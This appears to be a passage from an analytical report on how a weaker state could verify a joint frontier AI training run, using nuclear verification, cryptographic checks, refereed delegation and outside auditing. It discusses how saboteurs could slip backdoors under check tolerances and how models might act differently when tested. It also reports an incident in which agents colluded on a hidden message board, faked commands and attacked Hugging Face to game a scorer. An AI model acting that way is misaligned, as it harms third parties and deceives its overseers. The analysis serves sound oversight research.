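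They also wrote the software for the later plutonium instrument twice. One version was in Ada, a programming language that people can read fairly easily. A program called a compiler turns Ada into the binary code that the machine runs, so a careful inspector has to check the compiler too. The other version was in assembly code, which is laborious to read but much closer to the machine's own instructions, so the program that translates it has less to do. Both versions carried out the same calculation, so the researchers could compare how easily an inspector could authenticate each. By April 2015, the governments had not said which was better. The Banbury inspectors had a similar problem in matching Huawei's source code to the software in the networks. The plutonium program was small enough to write twice, but the software for a large training run would be far bigger.

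In autumn 2012 the team tested the instrument at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on plutonium samples that weighed hundreds of grams and had a range of isotope ratios. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards body, were present. The team then improved the calculation and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples, partly to estimate how often it would wrongly pass or fail a sample in the laboratory.

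A real inspection would be harder, because the inspectors would not know the right answer in advance. If a container failed, they would have to decide whether the host had cheated or the instrument had given a wrong reading. The project ended in 2016, when the team put its designs, code, test data and studies of software authentication online. After nine years, the team had a research tool that could check one ratio, and they said it was not ready for field use.

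### Confidence and familiarity

How much two states trust each other does not determine how confident they can be of noticing if one of them changes its behaviour. Norway and the United Kingdom argued in 2015 that verification has to produce high confidence regardless of how much the parties trust each other. They also warned that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in those people for confidence in the process. Inspectors had plenty of opportunity to make this mistake in the 2009 exercise, because they and their hosts grew friendlier as they worked.

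Inspectors who are familiar with a site's routine are still more likely to notice a departure from it. In the exercises, their confidence grew when they understood the facility's ordinary operations and fell when the host's information was ambiguous or inconsistent. Similarly, a novice who has watched weeks of ordinary restarts in a training run is more likely to notice a strange one, as long as the rival did not use those earlier restarts to deceive.

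From 2013 the UK, Norway and King's College London studied these effects in exercises with students from six countries, including Russia and the United States. The researchers controlled the technical information and the human factors in each exercise, and used interviews and questionnaires to see how both affected the students' assessments. Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, expected complete confidence to be impossible, or at best very hard, to reach, because the host would always have to withhold something. Students have less to lose than government inspectors, though, and the exercises can't easily reproduce the pressure of accusing a rival power.

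### How far the comparison goes

The Norwegians had relevant expertise. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, thought that most countries do, and the British side found that its Norwegian colleagues challenged long-standing opinions. They mainly lacked information, because the treaty and the host's security rules restricted their access to it. The weaker party in a joint training run would have nearly the opposite problem, with access to all the files but too few people who could interpret them.

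Lacking information and lacking expertise have a similar immediate effect, because an inspector without a container's drawings is no worse off than one who has them but can't read them. The remedies differ, though. Torland could have solved much of the Norwegians' problem in 2010 by handing over some plans, but it takes longer for a stronger party to teach a weaker one the skills it lacks.

Britain's parallel work with the United States gives some idea of how much secrecy limited its work with Norway. A 1958 defence agreement lets Britain and the United States share nuclear secrets, and in 2011 they monitored the dismantling of a realistic mock-up containing real fissile material at a working British weapons facility. Plant judges that they did far more together than Britain and Norway, with far less publicity. But the British and Americans also had more experience to draw on, so the difference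 isn't a clean measure of secrecy's effect.

Norway and Britain are also NATO allies, and the hosts' hostility in 2010 was role-play. *The UK - Norway Initiative* describes a 2011 workshop in London where delegates from twelve non-nuclear states pointed out that real inspections might be more hostile. Participants also attributed some of the project's success to the Norwegians' excellent English. Rivals might have neither a friendly relationship nor a common language.

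In the Trilateral Initiative of 1996–2002, two rivals, the United States and Russia, worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on ways for the agency to verify material from nuclear weapons while its form stayed secret. But both countries knew how to build warheads, and the intended inspector was an international agency, so the project offers little guidance on what happens when one rival has to inspect a more expert one. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a project of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, no treaty has yet provided for verifying warheads themselves.

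A joint training run would be easier to inspect than a warhead in one respect. Warhead inspectors arrive when the object already exists and have to establish what it is, whereas the supervisors of a training run can be present when the model is still a set of random numbers and follow it from one checkpoint to the next. Norway and Britain thought a state without nuclear weapons could do a similar task well, keeping track of an object once the inspection had begun. Some of the initialisation problem remains, because the chips, the data and much of the software will be older than the agreement, and the weaker party may have to take the stronger party's word for where they came from.

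Joint design is probably the most useful practice to borrow. A supervisor who adopts the other side's dashboard also accepts the design choices built into it, whereas Norway helped to write the specification, built its own copy and could take the modules apart. A weaker party could ask to do the same with a few small monitoring tools. To be a real partner in the design, it would need time and, like Norway, capable engineers of its own. One plutonium measurement took nine years, so the parties to a training run should start on their tools long before they start on the model.

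The comparison is weakest on what to measure. Physicists from rival countries can agree on what an isotope ratio is and how to calculate it. The two parties to a training run could similarly agree on how to confirm that a checkpoint is the one they both examined, but a model's loyalty to both of them is harder to define and measure. They could pick a substitute, such as the share of test questions on which the model treats the two countries alike, and agree on a threshold. They would still have to argue about which questions to include and whether the score is a good measure of loyalty. The plutonium ratio is also a substitute, since a container can hold weapons-grade plutonium without holding a warhead. But plutonium gives off the same gamma rays whether or not a detector is present, while a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

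In a joint run, an information barrier could still help protect the weaker party's secrets. That party may want to hide its test questions from the stronger one, which could otherwise train the model to answer them. A jointly built system could put the questions to the model and release only the score. The stronger party would then have to accept a result it could not fully examine, and it would want the same assurances about the system that the inspectors wanted about the green light.

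## Which checks work for a party that cannot follow everything?

The British inspectors of 2009 could compare two photographs of glitter on a seal without knowing anything about bombs. Computer scientists have developed similar ways to check a long computation by comparing records instead of understanding them. These methods suit the party with less expertise, because a novice can tell as well as an expert whether two strings of characters match. But each method needs something else in place of skill, such as computing power, a second copy of the run or an agreed right answer.

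### Commit now, audit later

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size, such as a model checkpoint, into a short string that serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. If the stronger party hands over the hash of a file today, it can't swap the file tomorrow without the weaker party noticing.

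In a joint training run, both sides would first hash the recipe, including every block of data, the code, the settings and the random seed (the number from which the computer derives all its "random" choices). During the run they would hash each checkpoint, the logs and a record of every decision the engineers made, and immediately exchange the hashes. They would store the files so that months later an auditor could ask for any of them, hash it again and check whether it had changed.

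*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to enforce rules on large training runs that separates collecting evidence from judging it. The developer would store a transcript of each run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, and inspectors would hold hashes to compare it with. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also separates these steps, but for rival states. Both proposals use hashes largely to protect the developer's secrets. In a joint run the weaker party can see the files anyway, so it mainly gains more time to judge the evidence.

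When the loss spikes in the middle of the night, the supervisor only has to make sure that both sides have hashed the checkpoint before the repair, the data the engineers skipped and the checkpoint after the repair. It no longer has to decide on the spot whether the engineers' explanation is true, because an adviser can examine the same evidence a month later, and so can an AI auditor that doesn't exist yet. A saboteur therefore has to evade future tools as well as a tired, inexperienced supervisor.

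Hashing is fast. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) hashed a model with eight billion weights, along with the two running averages that a common training rule keeps for each weight, in about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. Storage takes more planning. At four bytes per number, each checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights would take 12 terabytes, including the running averages, so a thousand checkpoints would take 12 petabytes. The disks would probably be a small part of the cost of a run that size.

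The method has two weaknesses. A hash shows that a record hasn't changed since a certain date, but the record may already have been false then, because engineers can hash an invented log as easily as a real one. The audit may also come too late, because if the auditor finds a fault after release, each side already has copies of the model. The parties would therefore need to agree to wait between the end of training and release, when both are most impatient to use what they have paid for.

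### Rerunning random pieces

A checker can test whether a training record is true by repeating part of the run. To repeat a segment, the stretch between two checkpoints, the checker loads the first checkpoint, trains it on the recorded data in the recorded order, and sees whether it arrives at the second. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the checker picks segments at random.

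The draw has to come after the two sides have exchanged hashes, or the saboteur will know which segments to leave alone. Neither side should control the draw. Each can pick a secret number and give the other side a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them to make the draw. The result is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random.

Suppose somebody has altered 1% of the segments. Each draw has a 99% chance of missing the altered ones, so the chance that 300 draws all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%. That leaves a 95% chance of hitting at least one. The number of draws needed hardly depends on the length of the run. If the parties have cut it into 100,000 segments, 300 of them are only 0.3% of the computing.

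Hitting an altered segment is only useful if the checker recognises it, so skill comes back into the sum:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − share altered × share recognised)^draws

A checker who recognises only half of the altered segments it draws succeeds 78% of the time, and needs 598 draws to get back to 95%. A party that is only moderately weak can therefore make up for its lack of skill with more computing. But a checker who cannot recognise that kind of alteration at all never succeeds, whether it makes 300 draws or 300,000.

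The 78% figure also holds only if the checker misses alterations by chance. It might instead recognise half of the *kinds* of alteration every time and the other half never. If the saboteur sticks to one kind, picked at random, the checker has at best a 50% chance of catching it. A saboteur who knows how the checker works would pick from the half the checker can't recognise.

Rerunning training is better for a novice than reading logs because, if an honest rerun always gave exactly the same weights, anyone could recognise any difference. Ordinary hardware introduces small rounding differences, though, so the checker needs a tolerance. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) divide the distance between the recorded and rerun weights by how far the weights moved during the segment, and accept the segment if the ratio is below a threshold. Somebody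 has to choose that threshold, and the check will miss any change that fits under it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a small change to the weights could be enough to insert a backdoor.

Sampling is also weak against a saboteur who changes only one segment of the run. Later segments pass the check because each starts from the altered weights and continues correctly. The checker's chance of finding the bad segment equals the share of the run it repeats, however short the segments are, so a 95% chance requires repeating 95% of the training.

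### A rival who doesn't want to get caught

Random checks can deter sabotage even when they might miss it. Cryptographers used to design mostly for two kinds of opponent, one who follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, and one who may break them in any way. Defending against the second kind takes a lot of computation. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) introduced a kind in between, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They thought this was realistic for many business, political and diplomatic settings.

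Their definition doesn't rule out successful cheating. It requires that the honest side detect any attempt with at least some fixed probability, which they call the deterrence factor. If a cheater who is caught loses the prize, cheating pays on average only if

(1 − deterrence factor) × gain > deterrence factor × penalty

With a deterrence factor of 95%, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 19 times the penalty. With the half-skilled checker's 78%, the gain only has to be 3.5 times the penalty, and with a blind checker any gain is enough.

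Aumann and Lindell point out that the law would deter fewer bank robbers if they could keep the money after their arrest. Similarly, if a joint run is audited after release, a saboteur keeps the gain even when caught. Even with a 95% chance of detection, the penalty would then have to be slightly larger than the whole gain to deter sabotage. If the audit comes before release, a saboteur who is caught loses the gain, so a penalty of about a nineteenth of it is enough. This is a strong argument for making both sides wait for the audit before release.

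A rival state may not behave like a covert adversary, since it might accept a diplomatic scandal if the prize were control of the most capable AI in the world. If the gain were 100 times the penalty, the deterrence factor would have to be just over 99%, which takes about 460 draws instead of 300. So a bigger prize is not much of a problem in itself, as long as the saboteur has to alter 1% of the run and the checker can recognise alterations in what it draws.

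A skilled saboteur would target those two conditions. Cankaya notes that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the checks and use only the attacks that reliably get through. The stronger party in a joint run would be good at this, so the weaker party should not calculate its deterrence factor from alterations it thought of itself. It might do better to keep some tests secret or leave them until later.

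It also needs a plan for honest mismatches. Cankaya observes that a failed check alone doesn't reveal whether the cause was cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If one honest segment in a thousand fails for such reasons, 300 draws will produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. The stronger party can then explain away a real alarm as another glitch. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

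Even a correct finding may not persuade anyone else. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) states that in the original covert model, the honest side can detect cheating but cannot prove it. The paper builds on a later version of the model that gives the honest side a proof any third party can check. A weaker party would need such a proof more than most, because others have little reason to take a novice's word.

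### Two runs and a referee

A complete second run with identical arithmetic would almost certainly expose even one altered step, because the change would carry into every later checkpoint and the final hashes wouldn't match. But the mismatch wouldn't show which side departed from the recipe. Each side would blame the other, and a weaker party with a history of false alarms would probably lose the argument.

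*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes a way to settle such disputes. A client with a weak computer gives the same job to several powerful servers and gets the right answer as long as one of them is honest. When two servers disagree, the client referees by asking both for a hash of their computation's state at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the first disagreement must be in the second half; otherwise it must be in the first. The client keeps halving the stretch that contains the disagreement, so a run of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. This leaves a single step where the servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The client carries out that step itself to see which server got it wrong.

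Arun and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks and found that comparing a batch of hashes in each round was quicker than repeated halving. If each side saves 100 checkpoints at every level of detail, three rounds cover a million steps, and the two sides repeat only about 1% of the training to settle a dispute. One training step of a large model is still too much work for a weak referee, so a second search narrows the dispute to one of the many operations within the step, most of which are multiplications of large tables of numbers. Each side lists the hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ. If the two sides disagree about which operation should come next, the referee can look it up in the agreed design. Otherwise the referee may have to carry out that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing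 resources needed to run the model.

All this depends on different machines getting identical results when nobody cheats, and normally they don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant figures, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Different chips add in different orders, so the referee would end up investigating tiny rounding differences as possible cheating.

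Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a software library that fixes the order. With the library, training a model with one billion weights took 67% longer on one Nvidia chip and 374% longer on a less powerful one. The library handles only 32-bit arithmetic and runs on only a single chip. A frontier run uses thousands of chips and usually lower-precision arithmetic, so the library would need a good deal more engineering before two governments could rely on it.

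The method also needs a second party that can run the computation. This is a heavy requirement, but the weaker party may be able to meet it. A country can be good at keeping thousands of chips working and still be poor at finding hidden faults in a model. Refereed delegation suits such a country well because it relies on the first skill. Arun and colleagues worry that hired trainers might collude, or suffer the same fault because they rent space in the same data centre. Rival states are better suited to the method than commercial suppliers because they are unlikely to collude, but they might well share a fault if the weaker party runs the stronger party's software. Both would then get the same wrong result, so there would be no dispute for the referee to settle.

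A referee can help the weaker party persuade others and find its own mistakes before it accuses anyone, but the weaker party doesn't need one to know that it followed the recipe as best it could. It could repeat only segments that it draws at random, rather than the whole run, and call in the referee when one doesn't match. This takes much less compute but, like any sampling, can easily miss a single alteration.

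### Proofs about training

Instead of relying on a second run, the stronger party could in principle supply a mathematical proof that it trained the model as agreed. Modern cryptography can produce such proofs for any program, and they are short and easy to check. But Arun and colleagues estimate that making one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running the program, and that proving a single training step of a small network takes about 15 minutes.

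The gap is closing for inference, which means running a finished model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes real-time proofs of inference for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. It lists assurance about training as a direction for future research. The parties would therefore have help at release, when they want to know which model is running, sooner than during the training run.

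Choi and colleagues propose a check that takes less work but gives less certainty. The developer hands over a training transcript, and the checker tests whether the claimed data produced the weights. To keep the developer from choosing the starting point, the method first requires it to hash every item of data, combine the hashes and derive the random seed from the result. The seed fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing one item changes both. A saboteur can't easily craft a document to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when the model reaches that document. The developer still supplies one small random number, which the two sides in a joint run could draw together.

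The next test uses a habit of language models. A model predicts text that it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. For each item, the checker calculates

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on this item

In an honest run, the model's memory of a training item tends to peak at the checkpoint right after it trained on that item, so a plot of data segments against checkpoints shows a bright diagonal. Choi and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's small GPT-2 language model, which has 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. When they faked a transcript by joining the start of one run to the end of another, the weights jumped at the join and the memory of earlier data broke off. When they disguised the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, the diagonal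 disappeared. Testing 1% of the data added about 1.3% to the compute used for the run, not counting any segments the checker chose to retrain.

A novice can easily see a missing diagonal. Undeclared training data is harder to detect, because nobody can test for a document they don't have. In the GPT-2 experiments, adding 5% of computer code to a segment of ordinary web text moved the weights suspiciously far, and retraining the segment confirmed that something was wrong. But the method doesn't catch a modest addition to a few segments, so it can't yet find a backdoor. Choi and colleagues also say that it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data during training, so nobody can fix the order in advance. This excludes much of post-training, which does the most to shape whom the model obeys.

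The researchers who proposed these tests call them an opening proposal and prove nothing about attacks they didn't think of. An earlier scheme of this kind, called proof of learning, had already been broken. A weaker party that relied on the new tests would need someone to follow the literature and tell it if someone breaks these too.

Another line of research checks the finished model and largely ignores how the developer made it. In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, a lecture at MIT, Shafer (2026) uses the example of a buyer who finds that a seller's model is 80% accurate. The buyer can measure that with some examples of its own, but it's harder to know whether an honest seller would have got 95% from the same data.

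In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) studied when a buyer can settle such a question by interrogating a seller it doesn't trust, using fewer examples than it would need to train a model itself. This is possible for some kinds of problem, but for at least one other, checking takes about as many examples as learning. The proofs concern simple mathematical functions, such as those that turn a string of zeros and ones into a yes or no. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) extended the methods to more classes of these functions. In 2026, researchers were still working out how the problem relates to other questions in the theory of testing (*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*). Nobody has a protocol of this kind for a large language model.

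Two rival experts are much more useful than one. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, consider a judge with few resources who has to pick the more accurate of two models. Correct answers are hard to obtain, perhaps because each takes a laboratory experiment on a protein. To measure the models to within one percentage point with a single untrusted expert, the judge would need roughly 10,000 answers from the expert and 100 obtained independently to catch any lies. With two competing experts, at least one of them honest, the judge needs to obtain only one answer independently. It asks both experts for all 10,000, and if they disagree anywhere, it checks one disputed answer and believes the expert who got it right.

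Two parties to a joint run would be natural competitors of this sort. They could use the method to choose between two candidate models, as long as they agreed on the questions and on what counts as a correct answer. Distinguishing models that are nearly equally good is harder, and the computing the experts need can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

### Followed, not fair

Checking that a run followed the agreed recipe will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the training data when both sides signed. Every hash will match, every rerun segment will come out right and the referee will have nothing to do. Dai's staple-maker would likewise have seen every check pass if it had agreed to the successor with equal weights for both goals. A bank in 1977 could confirm that its new chip used the published DES tables without learning whether the tables hid a trap door.

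Agreed procedures can take a few decisions out of the stronger party's hands. If the parties draw the random seed jointly, nobody has to judge whether the order of the data was manipulated. They can also write common repairs into the recipe, such as a rule that after a loss spike of a certain size the run goes back to the last checkpoint and skips a fixed amount of data. The checker can then rerun the repair like any other segment. But chance can't decide how much of the data should come from each country, or what the model should learn to treat as a good answer. Competing experts don't help much with these choices either, because there is no experiment to show which of two models is fairer to both governments.

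These procedures do change the point at which the weaker party needs expertise. Without them, it needs people who can judge each restart while the chips stand idle. The procedures shift much of that judging to a fixed recipe that the parties can study for months before the run begins. The weaker party therefore has time to send the recipe to people who know more than it does.

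## Can outside experts make up the difference?

States that lack expertise already get outside help. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites on behalf of all its members. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law in Geneva works only for poorer countries in trade disputes. And in 2026 AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. But the weaker party still has to decide which experts to believe, which is hard when it can't judge their advice.

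### Choosing an expert

Suppose half the advisers for hire are like the expert in the earlier example, who flags 80% of runs with a hidden departure and 5% of honest ones. The other half are like the novice, who flags 30% and 20%, but they have a confident manner, and the weaker party can't tell the two groups apart. An alarm from a random adviser then raises the weaker party's suspicion from 10% to just under 33%, about half as high as a real expert's alarm would. The weaker party would halt the run only if its suspicion reached one in three, so it would let the run continue, as it would have without any advice.

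Reputation helps less here than in most trades. A homeowner soon finds out whether the plumber fixed the leak, but a client may never learn whether the adviser was right to call a training run clean. Economists call such services credence goods.

The client can still test the candidates by asking a third party to plant faults in ten small training runs and mix them with clean ones, so that nobody passes by flagging everything. A real expert would catch at least six of the ten faults about 97% of the time, and the confident novice about 5% of the time. The client needs no technical skill to mark the test, since the third party can supply a sealed list of answers. But the test covers only the kinds of fault that the third party thought to plant.

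### Experts with opposed interests

Another option is to listen to two experts who want different things. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied informants who can hide facts but can't forge them. Say the stronger party has tested the model for bias and holds a certificate with a score from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). If the weaker party treats a missing certificate as a 1, the stronger party should produce any score of 2 or more, so a missing certificate does mean a 1. A single self-interested informant is then enough. But the weaker party must know what its partner would like it to believe, and it must know that the test exists, because otherwise it won't notice that a score is missing.

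A second informant can make up for that ignorance if the two informants' interests are sufficiently opposed. Milgrom and Roberts showed that even a naive listener reaches the right decision as long as, for every wrong decision, somebody with the facts would gain by correcting it. Competition alone doesn't guarantee that somebody would. If the stronger party's engineers and the weaker party's hired adviser both want the run to finish on time, both may leave out the awkward test and give the client matching accounts.

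Logs that both sides hashed during the run fit this model fairly well, because they are hard to alter afterwards. But much of an adviser's work is opinion, such as whether a loss spike looks like bad data or like tampering. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) deals with claims that the listener can't check. Two experts who know the truth speak one after the other, and each wants the decision to lean a certain way. If both lean the same way, the listener gains nothing by consulting the second. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, although one round of advice still doesn't bring out the whole truth. A chance to rebut can do so. (Proposals for debates between AI systems use a similar idea.)

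So the weaker party should want an adviser who would gain from exposing the stronger party's mistakes, and a procedure that lets each side answer the other. The models behind this advice assume that the experts know the truth, but even the best engineers may not know whether an AI has a hidden aim. Two opposed experts could then argue for weeks without revealing it.

### One inspectorate for everyone

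The IAEA checks states' records of their nuclear material with measurements, seals and cameras. A small country can benefit without having its own enrichment specialists, because it gets the same conclusions as every other country. A joint training run could have a similar body, with staff from both parties and from third countries, that neither party could dismiss alone.

An outside inspection body still has to get its expertise from somewhere. For decades, new IAEA inspectors have learned to measure nuclear material at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. That doesn't make them American agents, but inspectors trained by one party may also miss what that party misses.

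The International Atomic Energy Agency proposes inspectors, but the state being inspected can refuse them. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, complained that it had removed about a third of the most experienced people assigned to the country. The inspections continued without them. A stronger party could use the same right to exclude an expert it feared, and the weaker party might not realise how much it had lost.

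Competent inspectors can also miss a serious violation because their rules limit what they may inspect. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme elsewhere. States later negotiated wider inspection powers. An agreed list of checks could limit the inspectors of a training run in the same way.

The AI industry has tried this on a small scale. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Four competitors showed one outsider things they would be unlikely to show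 each other. But all four companies are from the same country and volunteered, and none was relying on METR to find sabotage by the other three.

### Lawyers for the poorer side

A country that thinks another has broken World Trade Organization (WTO) rules can bring a complaint, but it needs specialised lawyers to do so, and many poor countries don't have them. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law opened in 2001 to provide this legal help. Rich members pay much of the cost. Developing countries that belong to the Centre get free legal opinions and cheap representation in disputes, and the Centre never acts for the rich members. In 2004 it helped Bangladesh challenge Indian duties on its batteries, which was the first WTO complaint by a least developed country. India later removed the duties.

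The Centre's wider effect is less clear. In *Developing Countries, Dispute Settlement, and the Advisory Centre on WTO Law* (2010), Chad Bown and Rachel McCulloch compared developing countries' use of WTO dispute settlement before and after the Centre opened. They found little sign that it drew in countries that had never complained before, although it seemed to help those that already did. A country has to notice that another has broken the rules before it can ask a lawyer about it. The weaker party in a training run would similarly need enough staff of its own to know when to call its advisers.

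Success rates are a poor measure of the quality of legal advice. Complainants win most WTO cases that reach a ruling, whoever represents them, partly because governments tend to bring cases they expect to win. Cheap lawyers might encourage a country to bring harder cases and so lower its success rate, even if they argue every case better. The statistics also omit hopeless complaints that lawyers persuade a government not to file. It would be just as misleading to judge a training run's advisers by how many alarms they raise.

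Good lawyers also can't give a weak client power. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against the United States over online gambling, and in 2007 it received permission to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the American restrictions stayed in place. An adviser could likewise win the technical argument and still fail to stop the run if the client lacks power.

The most useful feature to copy is clear loyalty. The experts who explain a loss spike to the weaker party would work only for that party. They would be harder to find than WTO lawyers were, because WTO rulings are public and a lawyer can learn the subject at a university, while much of the craft of training a frontier model is known only inside a few companies.

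### The assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that arrangements for outside assessment of frontier AI companies are weaker than those in many other industries. Most assessors use public information and products that anyone can buy. They often can't tell exactly how a company ran its tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. When a company does give assessors inside access, it usually does so under a one-off contract that the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish.

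Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including their computer security, internal use of models and how they make safety decisions. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, because findings can go out of date within days if the model changes.

Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how far an auditor has to take the company's word:

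- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about one particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers risks across the company.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, with auditors assuming less and checking more claims directly.
- AAL-4 requires enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter to the conclusions.

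They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judge that nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons.

This is a problem for a joint training run, because the weaker party worries that its partner is deceiving it, and only AAL-4 addresses that. AAL-2 might be enough for a business that buys an AI model, since it mostly worries about mistakes. The weaker party has a right to files that company auditors have to negotiate for, but ruling out deception in even one suspicious episode would still take a lot of skill.

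### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other began to cooperate on ways to cheat, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research.

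*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes unusual cooperation from OpenAI. The investigators had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the agents' secret message board, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth.

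OpenAI first provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI returned with a much larger set. To check how complete it was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. A novice could learn to use this check on a training log.

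They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and whether the incident was part of a pattern. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use, and they couldn't fetch data from OpenAI's systems themselves. At least 96 transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out more convincing ones.

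The three also couldn't read everything, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. All the reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them. Some of the best-qualified outsiders in the field therefore relied on the host's tools, much as a novice would.

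They also acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. An adviser who needs the stronger party's goodwill to get future work will partly serve that party's interests.

The gap about training matters most to the supervisor of a joint run. A weaker party that found its model behaving oddly would mainly want to know whether somebody had trained it to do that, and this investigation could not have established that.

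### The pledges of September 2026

Outsiders who stay throughout training might do better. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to bring in outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with access like an employee's. By early December the two companies had done rather different things.

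Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. They do not have access to customer data, conversations with lawyers or the architecture of the models. Clubic also reported that Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance.

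METR published its first results on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though they could still publish their main conclusions about risk. METR released its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe but, unlike Anthropic, thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

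METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is good evidence of its independence, but the public still has to accept much of its reasoning without seeing it. A weaker party could avoid this problem by insisting that its advisers be allowed to show it everything they see, even if the public version is heavily redacted.

OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR would study the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research would look for models that covertly work against their developers, using a team of six for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce would examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire would look inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

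OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are tighter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, with staff whom OpenAI must approve. OpenAI decides on every request for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. It can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take a dispute to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce considers this access "not comparable" to an employee's.

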